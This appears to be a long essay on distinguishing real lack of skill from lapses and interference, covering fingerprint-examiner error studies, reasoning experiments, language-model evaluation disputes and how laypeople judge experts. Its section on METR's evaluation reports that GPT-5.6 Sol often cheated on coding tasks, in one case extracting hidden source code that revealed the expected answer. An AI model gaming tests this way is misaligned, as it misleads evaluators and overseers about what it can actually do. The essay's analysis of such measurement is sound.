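If fingerprint errors were all lapses, such as a moment's inattention, a second examiner would seldom repeat them. False identifications fit this pattern fairly well. The six in the 2011 study came from five of the 169 examiners, and no two examiners made the same one. On average, 23 examiners judged each pair of prints, so if a pair had been misleading enough to fool 15 per cent of them, about three others should have made the same mistake. In five of the six cases, a large majority of examiners correctly excluded the pair. Nobody repeated another examiner's false identification in the 2022 study either.

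Meagher was therefore right that such errors usually have more to do with the individual examiner than with the prints. But some probably reflect lasting faults rather than momentary lapses. One participant made more than half of the false identifications in the 2022 study. In Miami-Dade, examiners who saw the same prints again repeated about three in ten of their own false identifications, which are hard to explain as clerical errors.

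False exclusions are different, because 85 per cent of examiners in the 2011 study made at least one, and one examiner after another erred on certain prints. Of the 18 examiners who compared one pair, in which the known print was badly distorted, 15 wrongly excluded it and none correctly identified it. If errors were independent of the prints, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.3 per cent, of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the true figure at 0.85 per cent. So once one examiner has wrongly excluded a pair, the chance that a second will do the same is about 16 per cent (0.85 ÷ 5.3), three times what it would be if errors were independent. In the 2022 study, different examiners reproduced 15 per cent of the false exclusions.

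It would be strange if 15 of 18 working examiners had all lost their skill on the same pair. More likely, they applied it as usual to a misleading print, as the doctor did with her five patients. The comparison isn't perfect, because the other three examiners avoided the mistake by not reaching a conclusion. Perhaps an ideal examiner would always notice such distortion and do the same. The figures show that ordinary competent practice produces errors, but not that nobody could have done better.

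An examiner can also avoid errors by rarely reaching a definite conclusion. One participant in the 2011 study made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5 per cent of the pairs from different fingers. Ulery and colleagues call such an examiner accurate but ineffective. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the disagreement between examiners to differences in how much evidence each wants before reaching a conclusion.

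### The official position today

Since 2018, the US Department of Justice has forbidden its own examiners to testify that fingerprint examination is infallible or has a zero error rate. The appeal judges in Mitchell's case had already said in 2004 that trial courts could exclude experts who refuse to discuss their error rates. They saw no such refusal in Mitchell's case, although Meagher had testified in it.

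Courts still admit fingerprint evidence, and some forensic experts still claim a zero error rate. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines about error rates. Some said that a false positive was "impossible", and 79 per cent of the examiners could not name a source for their estimates.

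## Lack of skill, or interference with it?

When a fingerprint examiner names the wrong person, the head of the laboratory has to decide what to do. If she never learned to recognize a distorted print, she needs training, and somebody should recheck her old cases. If she knows how to recognize one but was exhausted that night, she needs shorter shifts, and only that week's work is in doubt. The error looks the same either way. On the possession reading of Thrasymachus' claim, she lacked the skill in both cases, so the claim doesn't help the head of the laboratory choose between these responses. On the fallibilist view the two cases differ, but he needs evidence before he accepts tiredness as the explanation, because it is a convenient excuse.

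### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave this distinction its usual modern names in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is what she says on a given occasion. If she loses track of a long sentence and ends it with a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, a linguist won't conclude that she doesn't know English grammar. She would probably notice the mistake herself if she heard a recording. Competence in this sense is close to what Sosa calls the seat of a skill, as opposed to the person's shape and situation.

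The distinction guards against hasty conclusions from both success and failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a single success or failure doesn't prove whether a capacity is present. But the distinction also makes excuses easy. A linguist who attributed every ungrammatical sentence to performance could never discover that a speaker's grammar was faulty, just as no wrong identification could count against Meagher's method.

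### Four cards

Psychologists and philosophers have had this argument about human reasoning in general. Much of it concerned a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this is true of the four cards?

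Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since the rule allows any letter with an even number. In the classic experiments, only about one person in ten got this right.

People do much better with some other versions. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, asked students to imagine policing a rule that anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. The cards showed "beer", "coke", "22" and "16", and nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose "beer" and "16". Perhaps they already had the logical skill, and the abstract letters and numbers had interfered with it. Or perhaps they knew how to catch underage drinkers but had no general skill in reasoning with "if".

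The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that no experiment could show ordinary people's reasoning competence to be faulty. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To say that people reason badly, a psychologist needs a standard of good reasoning.
2. Such a standard ultimately rests on ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are good.
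3. A correct description of people's reasoning competence rests on the same intuitions.
4. So their competence cannot fall short of the standard.

If people nevertheless give wrong answers, something other than a lack of skill must explain the errors. Cohen thought that some experiments, including the four-card experiment, create a kind of illusion, that others test whether people have studied statistics, and that in others the psychologists themselves had applied the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

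This is better than Thrasymachus' position, because Cohen gives a reason why competence and the standard must agree. The weak point is the second step. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had objected in 1980 that some people still endorse bad inferences after thinking about them. A gambler may believe, on reflection, that a run of reds makes black more likely on the next spin. If considered intuitions set the standard, it is hard to see why he is wrong. Cohen could reply that the gambler hasn't reflected enough, but then Cohen would need to say how much reflection is enough without waiting to see whether the gambler changes his mind.

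Even if Cohen is right, his conclusion does not show how often people reason well. A doctor who misreads a medical test result because she never studied probability is competent in Cohen's sense, but her patients have as much reason to worry as if she were incompetent.

### What random slips would look like

Keith Stanovich and Richard West's *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) describes a way to test the excuse that wrong answers come from momentary lapses, such as distraction or brief confusion. If they do, a person who slips on one problem should be no more likely than anyone else to slip on the next. Suppose that 30 per cent of students get one problem wrong and 30 per cent get another wrong. If the errors are independent, 9 per cent should get both wrong (0.3 × 0.3). If 18 per cent do, something lasting about the students or their circumstances is affecting both answers. Random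 slips should also be unrelated to a student's general ability.

Stanovich and West compared students' results on many of the best-known reasoning problems. Students who did well on one problem tended to do better on others and to have higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, though the correlations were moderate. They concluded that lapses explain only a small part of the gap between how people reason and how they should, and that limits on mental capacity explain more of it on several tasks. They also found a few problems on which abler students were no more likely to give the answer psychologists count as correct. They suggested that psychologists might be applying the wrong standard to these problems, or that the students might reasonably have understood the questions differently.

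Among the psychologists who replied in the same issue, Robert Sternberg objected that the ability in question is not general. People who are good at academic puzzles do well on both the SAT and the reasoning problems, so a correlation between the scores may reveal little about how well people reason elsewhere. His objection limits what the results show about human rationality, but errors that come from being bad at academic puzzles still can't be excused as lapses.

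A more awkward reply is that carelessness can be a lasting trait. A student who rushes through the card problem because he is bored probably rushed through other tests too. Errors will then correlate across tests and with SAT scores, even if students like him could solve every problem by slowing down. The correlations show that the errors aren't all random, but they don't rule out a bad habit that repeatedly interferes with a skill. Moderate correlations also don't show that random slips are rare. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people, and slips could explain some of the rest.

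The wrong answers to the four-card problem are further evidence. There are sixteen possible selections from four cards, counting all and none, and fifteen of them are wrong. If people were slipping at random, their answers should be spread across many of the wrong ones. Instead, most people give one of the same two wrong answers, so their errors have a shared cause.

### Fair tests for machines

Researchers who compare people with machines face the same problem. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that they often tested the two on unequal terms. Image-recognition systems of the time would misname a picture after changes that no person could see. But people may avoid the mistake only because their eyes can't register the changes, which is little evidence that they understand pictures better. Firestone recommended giving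 machines some human limitations and people some machine limitations, and adapting the task to each where necessary.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define competence without mentioning knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They think that researchers readily suspect a model's successes of being hollow, but too seldom suspect its failures of being superficial. They describe three kinds of interference:

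- **Irrelevant demands of the task.** Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. They either asked it which of two sentences was better, or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the direct check, because the question also required them to make an explicit judgement about grammar.
- **Too little computation.** A model may get a problem wrong when it has to answer at once and right when it can first write out intermediate steps.
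- **Competing mechanisms.** A small network that has learned a general method for a kind of addition can still give wrong answers for a while, because examples that it memorized earlier interfere.

Unequal conditions can reverse a result. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

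A critic may suspect that any failure can be blamed on an irrelevant demand. Millière and Rathkopf propose a test: a demand is irrelevant to a competence if it causes trouble for parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. But the test can be hard to apply. Models did much worse on a set of letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. People have to keep count too, and to settle the dispute we would have to know whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or only a tool for it.

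It would also be unfair to judge people by what they could do in better conditions but models by their actual results, or the reverse. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring the mistakes people make on the same task.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

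In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. She may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 8 take 255, and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

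Each model did well on small puzzles and then failed completely beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost perfectly with 5 discs, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size.

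Critics soon offered excuses for the models. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely with an AI model, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because nobody can get six or more pairs across with a boat for three. Counting those attempts as failures was a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to smaller puzzles, but replied that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

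Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. One model had cut a solution short with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out all the moves for 13 discs. But 8 discs need only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own formula, and he acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that models choose to stop early. That doesn't fit the errors very well. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first illegal or wrong move with 8 discs typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and stopping early to save space wouldn't explain a wrong move before the stop.

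If length were the obstacle, shorter answers should fix the failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which models made one move at a time and the software blocked illegal moves. This did not delay the collapse either.

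On River Crossing, however, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. Their conclusion that the original failures were due to the unsolvable puzzles goes too far, because they changed the model as well as the puzzles. Gemini's success doesn't show that Claude could have got three pairs across.

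### Slips that add up

A solver who is good at every step can still fail a long puzzle. Suppose that a model makes the right move 99.9 per cent of the time and that its slips are independent. With 8 discs the puzzle takes 255 moves, so the model's chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.999²⁵⁵, or 77 per cent. With 10 discs it is 36 per cent, and with 12 discs it is under 2 per cent. A graph of these results would show a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

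If the real models slipped at a constant rate, their first mistake should come no earlier in a bigger puzzle, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from how the model DeepSeek-R1 picks its words. It then solved none of the 8-disc puzzles, down from 18 per cent, so the randomness had been helping slightly rather than causing the failures.

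In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) refine this idea. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of a text build up over a long task until the model gives a wrong answer. These inaccuracies are correlated, so the simple formula above doesn't fit. Their own formula, which has only two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, fitted the accuracy of three models well on most of eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, but failed completely in one case. They present this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The good fit shows that a gradual build-up of error can produce a sudden collapse in accuracy, but a limitation that always appears at a certain length is hardly a lapse.

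If slips are the problem, asking several times and taking a vote should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system showed a model only the current position, discarded answers that looked unreliable, and kept asking until one answer led by a set number of votes.

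Suppose that each answer is right 99 per cent of the time, that all wrong answers agree with each other, and that errors are independent. In such a vote, a wrong move will get four votes ahead before the right one does only about once in 96 million moves (99⁴), so the chance of making a million moves without a mistake is about 99 per cent. But if the model were usually wrong about some position, more votes would make the wrong move more likely to win. Since voting corrects slips but reinforces misunderstandings, its success here is good evidence that the model could choose the next move when that was its only task.

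Lawsen also avoided a million moves by asking models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they had excluded tools on purpose. A teacher who asks a student to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can do it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested the effect of tools by giving models a long logical formula to reconstruct one term at a time. Even leading models became much worse at finding the next term as the formula grew, but not when they could write and run code.

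The models of 2025 had a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't reliably carry out a long solution by themselves. Whether that counts as a lack of skill depends on which skill someone had claimed they had. A company that lets its model run code has little reason to care how many discs the model can move without it. But a limit on how much the models could write doesn't fully explain the failures, because they also failed when the answers were short.

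### Three scores for one programmer

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes software. METR reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

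The model often cheated, more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon under three different rules:

| What METR did with cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
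| discarded them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for counting cheating runs can decide the result. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person a full working day. It solves 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 8 times in 20, or 40 per cent, so day-long tasks are beyond its horizon. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the model succeeds 8 times in 14, or 57 per cent, and the same tasks are within its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 14 times in 20, or 70 per cent.

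Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can make it look better than it is, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. The reason for discarding them is that cheating doesn't prove inability, since a student who copied the answer might have been able to work it out. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the checks, which is a poor measure of programming.

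METR's standard rule, which predates its test of this model, is to count cheating as failure. This is the best rule for anyone who wants to know how often the model does the work as asked. It doesn't show how long a task the model could have done without cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The cheating also doesn't fit neatly as either a lack of skill or interference with it. It happened too often to be a lapse, and a model that can find the hidden answer in a testing system may well be a good programmer.

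### Two scores for one player

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different scores for another OpenAI model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it is not the share of games won. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

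Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

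OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's results appeared. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it explained that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Fixing both problems raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The complaint was an excuse made after GPT-5.6 Sol's bad result, though OpenAI backed it up with an experiment. It was also a prediction about Astra, and ARC Prize's own test confirmed it.

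The excuse is therefore a good one, but it isn't certain which part of it is right, because the harnesses differ in at least two ways. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent in the other. If that setting produces no hidden reasoning, deleting the reasoning can't explain this gap, so the summaries or something else must.

ARC Prize thinks a model with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, so it does not regard the Standard harness as a handicap. If a hospital shredded a doctor's notes every evening, her poor record would not prove that she was bad at medicine. But if she could keep a page of notes and wrote down the wrong things, she would be partly to blame, because keeping notes is part of a doctor's job. Astra's score of 62.7 per cent depends partly on its skill at keeping notes,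 while its 99.9 per cent came from a setup that largely relieved it of that job.

Either of Astra's scores is fair when compared with a score obtained under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8. That is still a very large improvement, but the published comparison used a more favourable harness for the newer model only.

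### How to recognize a lapse

These disputes suggest three tests that the head of the fingerprint laboratory could use on his tired examiner.

**If an obstacle caused the error, removing it should make the error disappear.** He can give her the same prints again after a week's rest, mixed with others so that she doesn't recognize them. If she now gets them right, tiredness becomes a much better explanation. He must not make the task easier in any other way, such as by circling the distorted part of the print, or he won't know what made the difference. The beer version of the card problem has this defect. If the failure remains without the obstacle, as when models made only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, the obstacle doesn't explain it.

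**An error caused by an obstacle should not keep recurring once the obstacle is gone.** A lapse can recur as long as its cause does, so an examiner on permanent night shifts may make many. But if she makes the same mistake when she is rested, or only on one kind of print, she probably lacks some skill. A bad night is unlikely to explain the errors of the Miami-Dade examiners who repeated their own false identifications.

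Someone should have stated the excuse before the result was known. The laboratory could fairly set this comparison aside if it had a rule that comparisons made after a twelve-hour shift don't count until somebody repeats them, and if it applied that rule to correct comparisons too. If it looks for signs of tiredness only after a mistake, it will nearly always find some. An excuse offered afterwards may still be true, but it needs support from correct predictions about what happens next, as OpenAI's had.

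None of these tests can settle a single case, because a rested examiner might get the print right by luck. An error can also fail all three without showing a lack of skill. The doctor who gave the same diagnosis to a hundred patients would make the same five mistakes again tomorrow, rested or not, and would need no excuse. To find out whether the examiner lacked skill, the head of the laboratory has to give the same prints to the best examiners he can find, without showing them her answer. If they get the prints right, she can learn from them. If they make the same mistake, more training of the usual kind is unlikely to help.

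## Can a client tell when an expert is acting within competence?

The head of the fingerprint laboratory can check his examiner against better ones because he works in the field and knows who they are. A patient who wonders whether his doctor is good, or whether she is competent in his particular case, usually has to find out without knowing any medicine, which Socrates once argued is impossible.

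### Only a doctor can test a doctor

In Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates recommends knowing what one knows and what one doesn't, he also asks (at 170a–171c) whether anyone could use such knowledge to examine other people. If a man knows about health, Socrates says, it was medicine that taught him, and not some general wisdom about knowledge. A person with only the general wisdom could tell that a doctor has "some kind of science or knowledge", but not that it is knowledge of health. The argument then goes roughly like this:

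1. To test whether a man is a doctor, you have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right.
2. Only someone who knows medicine can judge that.
3. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one, or who sincerely believes he is one.

If this is right, patients are in a bad position. They could ask a second doctor to vouch for the first, but then they would need a third to vouch for the second, and quacks could vouch for each other.

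The weak point is the second premise. A patient with a dislocated shoulder doesn't need to know any anatomy to notice that he can move his arm again. The philosopher Alvin Goldman builds on this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which traces the problem back to the *Charmides* and answers John Hardwig's claim that a layperson must rely on an expert blindly because he lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that the layperson lacks them, but argues that he may have his own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

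### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose one heart specialist tells a patient he needs a valve operation, and another tells him to leave the valve alone. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the patient might use.

A client can listen to two specialists argue. Most of their premises will be about things he can't check, such as how fast a leaking valve gets worse, so he can seldom confirm for himself that an argument is sound. But he may notice that one specialist answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick and fluent answers, because people can buy coaching in how to sound authoritative. He adds that the trade in such coaching was already prominent in the days of the sophists. Thrasymachus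 took part in it as a teacher of public speaking.

The patient can also find out what other specialists think. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a specialist says "operate" in 80 per cent of the cases that need an operation and in 20 per cent of those that don't. Her saying it multiplies the odds that he needs one by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the odds were even before, the probability is now 80 per cent. A second specialist who is equally good and judges independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Now suppose that the second specialist simply goes along with the first nine times in ten, whether the first is right or wrong. The two opinions together multiply the odds by

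(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9) = 4,

so the second opinion has added nothing. Goldman proves the general point, that a second believer adds weight only if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. A hundred disciples of one guru are therefore worth no more than the guru. The FBI's verifiers in the Mayfield case were perhaps not much better, and a patient can rarely find out whether his second opinion came from someone who had already read the first.

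Credentials are a third kind of evidence. A diploma shows that established experts approved of its holder, so it is worth only as much as their judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. This is the regress from the *Charmides* again, and it must end with an expert whose skill somebody has checked in another way.

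The patient can ask what each specialist stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about them. But both specialists may have interests, and one with no financial interest may still be incompetent. A bias that a whole profession shares is also very hard to see from outside.

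Goldman answers Socrates directly by suggesting that an expert's past record may be the best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person has knowledge the layperson lacks. A layperson can also judge a mechanic by whether the cars start again. There are thousands of medicines, so a doctor who repeatedly picks one that works is unlikely to be guessing. Once laypeople have verified a few experts like this, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend, which stops the regress.

 

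Goldman admits that people can seldom get these records, and that a juror can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Medical results are also harder to interpret than eclipses. A patient whose cold clears up a week after he took his doctor's pills has learned nothing about the doctor, because colds clear up anyway. Goldman therefore says that treated patients must recover faster than untreated ones, and somebody has to compare many of both to see whether they do.

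An excellent record shows only that an expert is usually right about a certain kind of question, so a client also has to check whether their question is of that kind.

### Two ways of drawing a field

Suppose a family doctor hears a murmur in a sixty-year-old man and refers him to a cardiologist. She scans his heart with ultrasound and tells him that one valve leaks slightly and needs no treatment. Before referring him, the family doctor could have checked that she had trained in valve disease, held a licence and saw adults with murmurs every week, and that her clinic had tested its scanner on patients like him. These facts define her field of competence before she gives her verdict, and they are the same whether it is right or wrong.

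Now suppose that the verdict is wrong. The leak is severe, but it looked small on the scan because the escaping blood ran along the wall of the heart. A defender of the cardiologist may say that leaks of this sort were outside her competence. Nobody had said so when the family doctor wrote the referral. If people define her competence afterwards by excluding whatever she got wrong, she will never make a mistake within it, but the next patient can't use that definition to decide whether to trust her.

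Suppose she has seen 200 such patients and was right about 190. Her record is 95 per cent if we define her field of competence beforehand. If we define it afterwards to leave out the ten errors, her record becomes 190 out of 190, but the next patient can't tell whether his case will fall within it.

Hindsight can still help to draw a better boundary. Suppose the clinic's files show that 20 of the 200 patients had had heart surgery before, and that 8 of the 10 mistakes were among those 20. The cardiologist was right about 12 of those 20 patients (60 per cent) and 178 of the other 180 (99 per cent). The next patient knows whether he has had heart surgery, so the family doctor can send him to somebody else if he has. The clinic should check the new boundary on new patients, though, because anyone who sorts 200 old cases in enough ways will eventually find a group that contains most of the mistakes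 by chance.

A field can also be too narrow to be useful. A patient might prefer to know how the cardiologist has done with sixty-year-old men who have exactly his kind of murmur, but she may have seen only ten. An expert who is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten cases in a row right (0.75¹⁰), so a perfect record over ten cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

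Defining an expert's field beforehand doesn't guarantee that their judgements within it will be correct. The cardiologist was wrong about two patients even within the better boundary. But the family doctor can check in advance whether a patient falls within that boundary, which isn't possible with Thrasymachus' precise sense of "expert".

### When experience produces skill

Often there is no record like the clinic's, and the client knows only that the expert has been doing the job for twenty years. Whether those years are evidence of skill depends on the job. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify which jobs turn experience into skill. Kahneman had spent his career showing that professionals' intuitions go wrong, and Klein had spent his admiring the intuitions of people like fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly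 agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They follow Herbert Simon in treating intuition as just recognition. A person recognizes a situation because she has met similar ones before, which only works if those situations contained something she could learn.

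Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter found that some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but the researchers identified a set of cues by going through particular cases with them in detail. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A sick baby soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse quickly learns whether her suspicion was right.

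Stock picking fails the first condition. If publicly available information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed its price up. A trader can practise for twenty years without finding a reliable cue. Some traders will do well by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that they are likely to mistake their luck for skill. Their clients may make the same mistake, since they cannot tell a lucky record from a skilful one while it lasts.

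Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his suspicions by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. This is an awkward case for Goldman's test, because his accurate record would have impressed any layperson who checked it, but a patient needed to know what happened to people he treated compared with people he didn't.

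The conditions hold for particular tasks rather than whole professions. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. They note that a financial analyst who can tell whether a company will sell its products may have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap. A title or a licence is therefore too broad a guide to competence, because it covers both the tasks a person is good at and those she isn't.

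Sometimes a field is regular enough for experts to do better than chance, but a simple formula does better still. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the experts were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein think formulas do better in noisy fields mainly because they apply weak cues more consistently than people do.

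A client can check these conditions without being an expert, which Socrates overlooked. A patient can ask his doctor how she finds out whether her diagnoses were right, and how soon. An emergency doctor who sends people home may never hear that one of them went to another hospital the next day. Good answers don't prove that she has learned from her experience, since people differ in talent and effort. But if she never finds out, her long experience is a poor reason to trust her.

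### Do experts know their own limits?

The client's task would be much easier if he could rely on the expert to say when a case is beyond her. Kahneman and Klein think that some experts do this well. Weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their area, perhaps because they learn of their mistakes quickly. Psychotherapists and financial professionals, who get late and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements, are more prone to overconfidence. Kahneman was overconfident himself when he interviewed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

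*Bold and Wrong* describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American general physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians got 55.3 per cent of the easier cases right and 5.8 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they asked for. With only four cases, two of them extremely hard, the study can't show how often doctors are this wrong in ordinary practice. But it suggests that a doctor may not sound much less confident when a case is beyond her competence.

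Fingerprint examiners judged their own accuracy better than the physicians did. In *Error Rates for Latent Fingerprinting as a Function of Visual Complexity*, Mnookin, Kellman and colleagues (2016) had 56 examiners make 2,292 timed comparisons and rate the difficulty of each one and their confidence in it. The examiners made 200 errors, and their ratings tracked their accuracy closely, though not perfectly. They may have done better than the physicians because a smudged print looks difficult, while a rare disease can look like a common one. Mnookin and colleagues could also partly predict which pairs would cause errors by measuring features of the images, such as contrast and print area. A laboratory could use such measurements to decide beforehand which comparisons are within an examiner's competence, without relying on her confidence.

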